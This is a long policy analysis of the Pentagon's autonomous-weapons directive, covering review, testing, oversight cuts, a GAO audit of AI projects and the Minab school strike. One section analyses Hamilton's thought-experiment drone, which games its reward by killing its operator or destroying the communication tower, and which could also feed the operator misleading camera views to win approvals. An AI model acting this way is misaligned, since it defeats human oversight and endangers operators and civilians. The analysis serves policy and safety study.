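Deputy Secretary Hicks launched Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. She said the drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. Experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially with swarms.

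Whether any of Replicator's drones needed senior review depends on whether they were armed and who selected the targets. Unarmed drones are outside the directive, and armed ones would be semi-autonomous if an operator selected each target. A swarm that found and attacked targets by itself under one operator's supervision would need approval, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. Replicator is publicly described as a program for "autonomous" vehicles, but that description does not show which of these cases applies.

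The Congressional Research Service has also become less definite. In 2019, it stated that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory. By March 2026, it wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country was developing such weapons or had already developed them.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress responded to the lack of information with a reporting requirement in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that officials had been "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the review and with what result. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* requires the Secretary of Defense to list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved for use, that have received waivers, that are still under review and that failed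 to gain approval. The Secretary must also give the dates of approvals and waivers.

The first report was due on December 31, 2025, and had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considered relevant. Each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, which could hold the most important details. The report goes only to the defense committees unless someone publishes it. Congress added legal reviews to the reporting requirement in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which also requires notice of waivers.

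The Secretary must state how long each waiver is expected to last, which at least puts a time frame on the emergency, but the law does not make the waiver expire when that time is up.

Horowitz's 2022 figure of zero appears to be the latest public count of completed senior reviews. There seems to be no official public count of waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (June 2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive to specific weapons.

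Even complete reports would leave out many relevant weapons, because Congress did not ask for a list of those that programs had classified as exempt. The reports would probably omit Patriot and any drone that has a dormant autonomous setting but that a service had classified as semi-autonomous. The directive requires programs to document such decisions, but the people making them come from the organizations that want the weapons, and the working group advises on a weapon's status only when a service or agency asks. Congress would probably learn more from a list of exemptions, with reasons, than from a short list of approvals.

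### An empty form or a brake on development?

The review is easy to dismiss as a formality because no weapon went through it in almost ten years, so officials cannot have used it to reject a dangerous design. Hawley's experience with Patriot also shows how little effect a requirement can have when officials can decide that existing practice already meets it. Allen, writing for CSIS in 2022, called the review "incredibly rigorous". That fairly describes its requirements, but they had not yet been applied to any weapon.

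The review could still have affected weapons that never went through it. A program manager who wants to avoid two rounds of approval has a reason to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets. Since 2023, the working group has also been able to point out problems before a service submits a weapon. A weak proposal might be dropped at that stage and never appear on Congress's list of weapons that failed to gain approval. This is a plausible defense of the review, but the department has published nothing that would let outsiders check it. The count of zero could reflect careful screening, confusion about the rules or a lack of interest in autonomous weapons.

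Wood and Hamilton worry that reviews will delay weapons that need frequent changes, and they think the time pressure is greatest in the senior review. Testing a machine-learning system can take longer than building the next version, so officials might approve software that is already out of date. If a review starts only when a weapon is ready to deploy and then finds a defect, engineers may also have to redo every later version built with that defect.

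That objection applies more to the approval before fielding than to the one before development, which exists partly to find problems early. It is also a reason to catch mistakes sooner rather than ignore them. A wrong target description is expensive to correct if testers find it late, but it would be worse for an army to discover it after an attack.

Wood and Hamilton therefore propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, so that review runs alongside development. An adviser who knew the valley might have told the drone's engineers about drilling trucks before they settled on a radar signature. But the companies would decide when to ask for advice, and an engineer who hadn't thought of drilling trucks might not know to ask about them. The advisers could make a senior review faster and better informed, but they couldn't replace officials who can refuse a weapon.

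## Testing for unintended engagements, and the 2026 audit of AI projects

Every weapon the directive covers must be tested, including Patriot and the others that are exempt from senior review. Under Department of Defense policy, the testing rules apply regardless of how a service buys a weapon or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. For an exempt weapon, testing is probably the best chance to discover a wrong target description before troops receive the weapon.

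### What the tests have to show

The 2023 text gives testing two aims. Weapons should function as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and they should be robust enough to minimize failures. The services must:

- verify and validate hardware and software, with repeated tests against cyberattack
- run realistic developmental and operational tests
- analyze any "unanticipated emergent behavior"
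- confirm that any AI is "robust according to design requirements"
- collect data after the first operational tests, and test later changes to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still working on a weapon's design. In operational testing, troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage.

A realistic trial needs a team to play the enemy. If a drone attacks anything with a launcher's radar signature, the team might hide its launchers under netting or fix radar reflectors to old buses. Such tricks are a good way to find weaknesses an enemy could exploit. But because the team's job is to defeat the drone, it has little reason to consider people who aren't trying to deceive anyone, such as a well driller whose rig might look like a launcher on radar.

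The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems defines emergent behavior as unexpected behavior that nobody programmed and that arises when simple components interact. The false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown is a fair example, if interference between Patriot radars did cause it. An attack on a civilian truck that matches the stored signature would not be emergent, because the engineers explicitly programmed the drone to attack whatever matches.

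The rule on AI is the narrowest of the five. A robust system keeps performing when conditions vary. If the design requirement is to attack a certain signature and the drilling truck matches it, a drone that finds the truck at night, in the rain and from any angle is very robust. A conscientious tester could read the rule more broadly, because it says to "verify and validate", and validation is supposed to look beyond the written requirements. But the words "according to design requirements" still direct the tester to the document that might contain the mistake.

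The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous behavior as often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Department rules have testers start work while others are still writing the requirements, but the guidebook says that for traditional weapons they have often been only minimally involved at that stage.

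### Operating states and retesting after changes

When engineers change a weapon's software after its first operational tests, testers must look for new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes the weapon's ability to move from one state to another.

Suppose a drone has four states. It can be on standby, searching for targets, tracking a vehicle while it reports the vehicle's position, or attacking. Its matrix might look like this:

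| From | To standby | To search | To track | To attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No | No |
| Search | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Track | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | No | – |

The drone must track a vehicle before attacking it, which gives someone time to call off the attack. Suppose enemy launchers start to hide within seconds, and an update lets the drone go directly from searching to attacking. The update changes only one cell in the matrix, but it removes the pause before an attack. Under the directive, changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E", and the Pentagon's operational test director decides whether they do. If an update added a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground for a target to pass, that state would need its own tests.

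The directive's definition allows for a vector, or list of values, because a single value may not describe a weapon's status. On April 2, 2003, the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode with their launchers on standby. The tactical director's order changed the launchers' status to "ready", and because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the next step was to fire. A matrix that listed only the launchers' status would have made this change look harmless.

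Longer lists quickly produce too many combinations to test one at a time. The drone above has 12 possible moves between different states. If it also had three modes and a radio link that could be working or broken, it would have 24 states and 552 possible moves. The manual lists combinatorial testing, a systematic way of covering interactions between inputs, among the methods testers should use.

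A state transition matrix doesn't record what the drone attacks. If engineers replaced the launcher's signature with a broader one, the drone would attack more kinds of vehicle but have the same four states and the same moves between them. Neither of the directive's specific triggers for more operational testing would apply. The general duty to test changes would still apply, and testers must also identify "other relevant changes", which could include a new signature. But the stated purpose of this testing is to protect "critical safety features", and the directive doesn't make clear whether a target description is one.

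AI now writes some of these updates. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security. The review covers logical errors and subtle bugs, so it should catch some faults, but it would not reveal a wrong requirement if the reviewer only checked that the code matched it.

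### How much a clean record proves

Unintended engagements should be rare, and tests measure rare events poorly. If a weapon has the same probability p of an unintended engagement in every trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5 percent, because a higher p would make such a record less likely still.

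The bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95 percent upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 percent |
| 300 | About 1 percent |
| 3,000 | About 0.1 percent |
| 60,000 | About 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000 |

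Three hundred trials without a mistake therefore show only that the rate is below about 1 percent. A weapon that attacked the wrong thing once in every 100 engagements would still have almost a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 trials. The testers would then need about 474 trials in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1 percent.

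The rate in the last row of the table, 1 in 20,000, is roughly the rate per coalition flight at which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. To show that a battery does better than that, testers would have to send 60,000 friendly flights past it without a shootdown. If they sent 300 and the true rate were 1 in 20,000, they would have a 1.5 percent chance of seeing a shootdown. The Army's tests before the war found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which suggests that some flight profiles caused the mistake much more often than the average implies. Testers who look for difficult cases can learn more from 20 trials than from thousands of typical ones. The guidebook recommends automated searches for outliers and tests at the boundaries of a system's performance.

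The directive calls for testers to use automated tools such as modeling and simulation "whenever feasible" when they retest software. A computer could run 60,000 engagements without the cost of firing missiles, but it would test the weapon only against the vehicles that someone had included in the simulation.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and that the rate of unintended engagements is constant, and a weapons test can easily violate both assumptions. Flying the same drone past the same launcher 300 times in the same weather is closer to one independent trial than to 300. The rate may change because an enemy who finds a decoy that works will use it again. After a software change, earlier trials are good evidence only if the change didn't affect how the weapon chooses targets. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't give a number, so any row of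 the table could satisfy it.

### One hundred launchers and twenty cranes

Even a very large number of trials won't help if testers score them against the wrong standard. Suppose a target description fits an enemy launcher but also fits a civilian crane. Testers put 100 launchers and 20 cranes in front of the weapon, and it attacks all 120.

If the testers score the weapon against the description, it made no errors in 120 engagements, so by the rule of three its error rate is below about 2.5 percent. If they score it against what the commander wanted, 20 of those engagements were wrong, or about 17 percent. More trials would make the first result more misleading. With ten times as many launchers and cranes, the testers could report an error rate below 0.25 percent, while 17 percent of the attacks would still be on cranes.

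The choice of objects on the test range matters as much as the scoring:

| Objects on the range | Errors, scored against the description | Errors, scored against what the commander wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 launchers | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 100 launchers and 20 cranes | 0 of 120 | 20 of 120 |

The mistake shows up in only one of the four results. A test can reveal a specification error only if its scenes and scoring are both independent of the specification. Testers have to choose which objects to bring to the range without using the signature, and record what each object really was.

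The same problem affects the standard measures for AI. The manual requires test plans to include precision, the share of a model's positive identifications that are correct. This weapon's precision is 100 percent if the testers' answer key labels every object that fits the description as a target, but 83 percent if a person has labeled the cranes as cranes. Recall, the share of real targets that the model finds, is 100 percent either way.

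The figure of 17 percent also depends on the mix of objects in the test. The weapon would make no mistakes in a desert with no cranes, but in a port with 20 cranes for every launcher, about 95 percent of its attacks would be on cranes. The Army had the same problem with Patriot in Iraq, where friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, is known for arguing that safety and reliability are different properties. A reliable part does what its specification requires, but an accident can still happen when every part is reliable, either because the requirements are wrong or because the parts interact in a way nobody planned for. She thinks this matters especially for software, which doesn't wear out and follows its instructions exactly. Software-related accidents therefore tend to come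 from flawed requirements more than from coding errors.

A well-known example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the legs produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software interpreted it as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs unfolded properly and the engines responded correctly to the command, but the software's requirements didn't specify that it should ignore that signal.

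If Leveson is right, some standard weapon safety methods do little to prevent this kind of accident. Engineers often install three computers that vote, so that two can overrule one that breaks, but all three would vote to attack the crane if they had the same wrong target description. Differential testing, another method the manual names, compares similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of faulty behavior, so it would not detect a wrong description that all the programs share.

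The guidebook includes Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, among its techniques for planning tests. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, rather than a list of parts that might break. They map who or what controls each action, identify when each command would be dangerous, and look for ways that could happen. For the weapon in the example, one loss would be the death of a crane operator. A command to attack would be dangerous whenever the object wasn't a launcher, and a civilian machine with the same signature could lead to such a command. The analysts would therefore have a reason to bring a crane to the range. The method still depends on somebody thinking of cranes, and programs are free to ignore the guidebook's advice.

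Defenders of the Pentagon's approach can reply that realistic operational trials exist to catch bad requirements. An officer who watches a weapon attack a crane can tell that something is wrong without consulting the requirements. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes operational testing as a check on whether a weapon will be useful in combat, "not just whether it meets technical specifications". The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise cautioned that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

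The reply is right about the purpose of operational testing, and the Army's tests of Patriot before the war show that such testing can work. But if the people planning a trial take their list of objects from the same documents as the engineers, they will leave out the same things. Operational trials are also expensive and come late, so there are usually too few of them to reveal a rare mistake by chance. Even when a trial does reveal a mistake, it may not be fixed, as the Army didn't correct the one it found in Patriot.

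### What the operational testing manual adds

The 2024 manual has detailed rules on where test data come from. Developers train a model on one dataset and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers, so that both evaluate the model on the same examples. The testers also keep an independent dataset that shares no examples with the others and that the developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the model performs as conditions change.

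Keeping this dataset secret stops developers from tailoring a model to the test and brings in scenes from outside the development team. But the manual tells testers to use existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning, which presumably concentrate on enemy forces and might include few cranes. A more promising provision has testers define what makes their data adequate. The example it gives is a measure of how closely the data represent the operational environment. A tester who applied that measure to a port would have to include cranes.

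The manual's scoring rules go beyond the written requirements. Testers must measure how often a system performs "unintended tasks" and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. They must also document unexpected outcomes. An attack on a crane should count under all three, provided the testers know that the target was a crane and that the commander didn't want to attack it.

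A wrong requirement can still affect the model before the independent testers see it. The manual allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the performance figures in its requirements. If those figures count attacks on anything with the signature as successes, training will make the model better at attacking cranes that have that signature.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers use the reward to specify what the system should do, but the system may find ways to earn it that they didn't want. This makes the technique especially prone to specification errors. Weapons that use it must still meet the directive's general testing rules, but the manual's procedures don't cover them.

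### Cuts in the operational test office

The military services run most tests of their own weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives the Secretary of Defense a separate assessment. Under the directive, it approves operational test plans for major programs and any others it oversees, and evaluates whether those weapons have met the standards for rigorous testing. It also directs the testing that follows a software change.

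In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) adds one senior leader to that total and reports that Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review, which had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. POGO noted that the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise.

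The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee testing of 173 weapon systems. GAO reported significant cuts to the officers who assess individual programs. With a staff of 46, the testing office would have almost four weapon systems per person, even if nobody did administrative work.

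Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not affect safety. This is plausible for faults, because the services have their own testers and good reasons to find parts that break. It is less convincing for specification errors, because a service that wrote the target description is likely to test its weapon against that description, and the central office is one of the few bodies that could object.

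The following summer, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that workforce cuts had left weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Operators' training cannot cover shortfalls that nobody has recorded.

Outsiders will also find it harder to learn what the tests show. In August 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the department was ending its public reports on weapons testing. The Pentagon said cuts to the test office would save money, while critics warned they could lead to costly mistakes. Because the department had made the office's annual reports and lists of weapons under oversight much less accessible, POGO has put copies in a public archive.

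### The 2026 audit of AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examines the department's "Responsible AI" program, which is meant to put the five ethical principles into practice. It isn't an audit of autonomous weapons or of Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the program's 2022 strategy.

A Senate committee asked for the review in its report on the defense bill for fiscal year 2025. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their projects included agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence, and automatic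 target recognition, which is the function most relevant to the directive.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its summaries of the projects through March 2026. By February 2026, officials knew of 378 AI projects across the department and thought the total was probably higher. The ten projects in the survey are less than 3 percent of that number, and GAO cautioned that the results don't represent the whole department.

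The main answers, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports them, were these:

| Subject | Answers from the 10 organizations |
|---|---|
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of the AI's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three didn't know |
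| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |

The tenets are six priorities the department set in 2021 for carrying out its ethical principles. If a project's requirements don't reflect any of them, a test "according to design requirements" won't check for them. The four organizations that hadn't identified operational risks may have a more serious problem, because a list of what could go wrong is the obvious starting point for choosing test scenarios. The answers don't show that any of the projects was unsafe, and some may not have involved weapons.

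According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps told GAO that it couldn't use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. The Air Force's problem is directly relevant to weapons because the directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit, and the testing manual relies on access to developers' training data.

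GAO also found weaknesses in the department's central oversight of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the responsible office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The council that coordinates AI work across the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four organizations told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 strategy.

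The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who runs the program, also had a change of supervisor in August 2025, from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The January 2026 AI strategy specified that Responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That instruction concerns how AI suppliers allow the military to use their models and is unrelated to whether a model identifies the right targets.

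GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the program's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The department agreed by email with both recommendations addressed to it, but GAO's report gives no completion date. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant positions while the office was restructuring.

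## Two specification errors set against the directive: an imagined drone and a school strike in Iran

In the crane example, the target description was wrong. In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a story about an attack that never happened, in which a drone with the right target description but the wrong objective attacked its own operator. In an actual strike on February 28, 2026, US missiles hit a primary school in Iran that military records reportedly still listed as a military site.

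### Hamilton's drone

Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in the UK. A drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on whether to attack. According to a summary by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so the drone attacked the operator in response to "no-go" decisions. In Hamilton's account, the drone was then trained not to kill the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

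The story spread quickly, and The War Zone, a military news site, had to add a correction to its article. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, the Royal Aeronautical Society announced on June 2 that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Gizmodo Australia reported Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

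The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave, but it is still a useful example for the directive because no part of the imagined drone breaks.

### How a points system can make the operator an obstacle

Business 2 Community quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "got its points by killing that threat". Such points are the reward in reinforcement learning.

Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else. It finds ten sites. The operator approves attacks on six and forbids attacks on the other four, perhaps because those sites are next to apartment blocks.

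| Plan | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Kill the operator and attack all ten sites | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The same plan, once engineers add a penalty for killing the operator | 100 | −200 | −100 |
| Destroy the tower and attack all ten sites | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Training favors whichever plan earns more points. The penalty makes one plan unattractive, but the drone can still gain 40 points by getting around the operator's refusals. If engineers also penalized attacking the tower, they would next have to think of the relay aircraft, the antenna and the drone's own receiver.

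A better fix would be to award points only for sites the operator has approved, so that killing the operator would earn nothing. But the points would still reward something slightly different from what the Air Force wanted, because the drone could earn more by getting more approvals, for example by sending the operator only camera angles that leave out the apartment blocks.

The published summaries of Hamilton's story leave vague whether the drone was physically able to fire without a "go". If it was not, killing the operator would leave it unable to attack anything. Killing the operator would help it only if silence counted as permission, or if the software let it fire without permission. The drone also could have learned to attack the operator and the tower only if the training simulator included them as things it could attack. The outcome is plausible for a drone with those design flaws,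 but much less so for one with a reliable lock on its weapons.

### The imagined drone under the directive

The same detail determines the drone's class. If it may attack when its operator doesn't respond, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon on an offensive mission and needs senior review. If its makers intend it to attack only sites that an operator has approved, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. A drone whose makers meant it to wait for approval, but whose software didn't make it wait, would probably also be exempt. It would then skip the explicit check on risks to non-targets, including its operator.

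Some of the directive's general rules fit this case well. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" in every covered weapon, exempt or not. The drone's attack on its operator came from the interaction of the points, the operator's refusals and the drone's freedom to fire, and nobody programmed it. It therefore fits the testing manual's definition of emergent behavior much better than an attack on a crane does. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, so testers would have to look for such behavior without a detailed procedure to follow.

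The principle that AI must be "governable" also applies. It requires that people be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. An operator-supervised weapon must also let its operator stop an engagement "in the event of a weapon system failure". A drone that can destroy its operator's only link to it meets neither standard, and an engineer could discover this from the design, before any test.

The rule that AI must be "robust according to design requirements" is less helpful because the result depends on how the requirements are written. The drone that destroyed the tower would score better than one that followed orders if the requirement were to destroy as many missile sites as possible, but it would fail if the requirement were to destroy only approved sites.

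Someone therefore has to check the requirement itself. The Department of Defense has the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assess "military requirements" for these weapons, including the main performance figures they must reach. This assessment could catch a bad objective, but the clause that assigns it gives no standard for judging requirements. Reviewers might find a figure such as "destroys 95 percent of missile sites" reasonable.

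### What happened in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school is in Minab, in southeastern Iran. On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Its count includes boys, although news stories often called it a girls' school.

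Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified victims by name and also counted at least 157 deaths, with at least 95 people wounded. Other counts vary, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile launched from Navy ships. Experts found that images of missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

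The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and the school building had once belonged to the base. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

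The missiles apparently hit the targets that officers had selected. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school building and 12 structures in the IRGC compound. This makes a stray missile unlikely and fits the school having been put on the target list by mistake.

The US government has been slow to confirm any of this. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth told reporters on March 4 that the strike was under investigation and said, "We, of course, never target civilian targets." As of June, according to Airwars, the United States had acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted in July that the military had evidence almost immediately. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on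 US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its findings until after the midterm elections.

The published explanation of the mistake therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials. But several news organizations, using their own sources, agree that the records were out of date, though they agree less about the role of AI.

### Who chose the target, and what AI contributed

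The error seems to have been in the records for years. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an intelligence analyst flagged changes at the site, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected. The records they used still listed the building as a naval facility.

Those records fed the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence data and helps staff plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That total doesn't show whether Claude had any part in listing the school.

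Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon's internal review, cited by EconoTimes, gave the most specific account. They said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

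Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* and this account can both be true, though they appear at first to conflict. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people approved the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was giving his own assessment, not describing the investigation's findings.

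AI probably made the mistake harder to catch rather than causing it. Like the symbol on the Patriot lieutenant's screen, a recommendation from Maven could look like independent evidence when it only repeated the old record. A person who approves targets in minutes also has little time to consider how old the data are.

Semafor reports that public information showed a school on the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare new photos with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the target was military.

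Later reporting weakens that excuse. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Such an alert would have shown that the intelligence needed checking, though it would not have identified the school.

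Comparing old and new photos of each site need not have taken much work. If each comparison takes an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. That seems feasible for strikes planned before a war begins, though not for targets that appear during a battle.

The Pentagon also had civilian-harm teams, which helped commanders confirm that targets were military and draw up "no strike" lists, which include schools. WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Hegseth had cut these teams by 90 percent. Bloomberg's sources said that none of the specialists assessed the Minab site before the attack.

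Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help if the AI compares each record with recent satellite photos, but if it uses only the same database, it will repeat the same mistake.

### Did anyone intend to attack a school?

The directive defines an unintended engagement as a use of force that hits people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". The officers who planned the strike meant to hit that building but, on the reported facts, did not mean to hit a school. Both can be true because a person can intend an act under one description and not under another. Oedipus meant to marry Jocasta, but he did not mean to marry his mother.

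If only the location matters, the strike was an intended engagement, because the missiles hit the building at the chosen coordinates. If the description matters too, it was unintended, because the officers wanted to attack a military facility and the building did not contain one.

The second reading fits the directive better. Under the first, even the destruction of the Tornado would not count as an unintended engagement, because the Patriot lieutenant intended to hit the object on her radar. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected, could then cause an unintended engagement only by hitting something else, however badly the operator had chosen.

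The first reading has some official support, though, because a Pentagon official tied the 2023 definition to what a weapon was designed to target. A Tomahawk is designed to hit whatever is at its coordinates, so by that standard it did nothing unintended in Minab.

The wording is also unclear when commanders and operators intend different things. The commander of the campaign presumably wanted to destroy a base, while the sailors who launched the missiles wanted them to reach the coordinates. If it is enough that either group did not intend the attack, the commander's lack of intention makes it an unintended engagement. A stricter reader could require that neither group intended it.

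The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the children's deaths might qualify even if the building itself counts as an intended target. This reading is awkward, because collateral damage normally means incidental harm from an attack on a legitimate target.

Iran's government denies that the strike was a mistake. Its foreign ministry spokesman called it "deliberate" and said it was partly meant to tie up Iranian forces with rescue work. If that were true, the strike would not be an unintended engagement, and the directive's measures against such engagements would be irrelevant. The reporting on the outdated records makes a deliberate strike much less likely than an error.

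An error can still be unlawful. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet the law-of-war requirement to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Unlike the directive's definition, which depends only on what the planners intended, these judgments depend partly on what they should have checked.

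### When the error is in the target list

The directive probably covers the missile. A Tomahawk guides itself to a target that a person has selected, so it fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the exclusions for unguided and manually guided munitions do not apply to it. The directive's scope mentions guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", but the word "including" introduces them as an example, so a missile with fixed coordinates can be covered even though it does not select its target.

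If the directive covers the missile, so does the duty to use it "with appropriate care", which the directive repeats for combatant commanders such as the head of Central Command. Ignoring alerts about old intelligence would be hard to reconcile with that duty. However, the directive has no rule on how recent target data must be or who must confirm them.

Maven is probably outside the directive, which excludes systems that are not weapons. That exclusion looks a little odd because the directive's glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which fits what Maven reportedly did for about 1,000 sites.

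Maven and the missile arguably form a single weapon system, in which Maven selects targets and the missile attacks them. That system would still be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, because a person approved each target before the attack. The argument for treating them as one system would be much stronger if the military removed that person.

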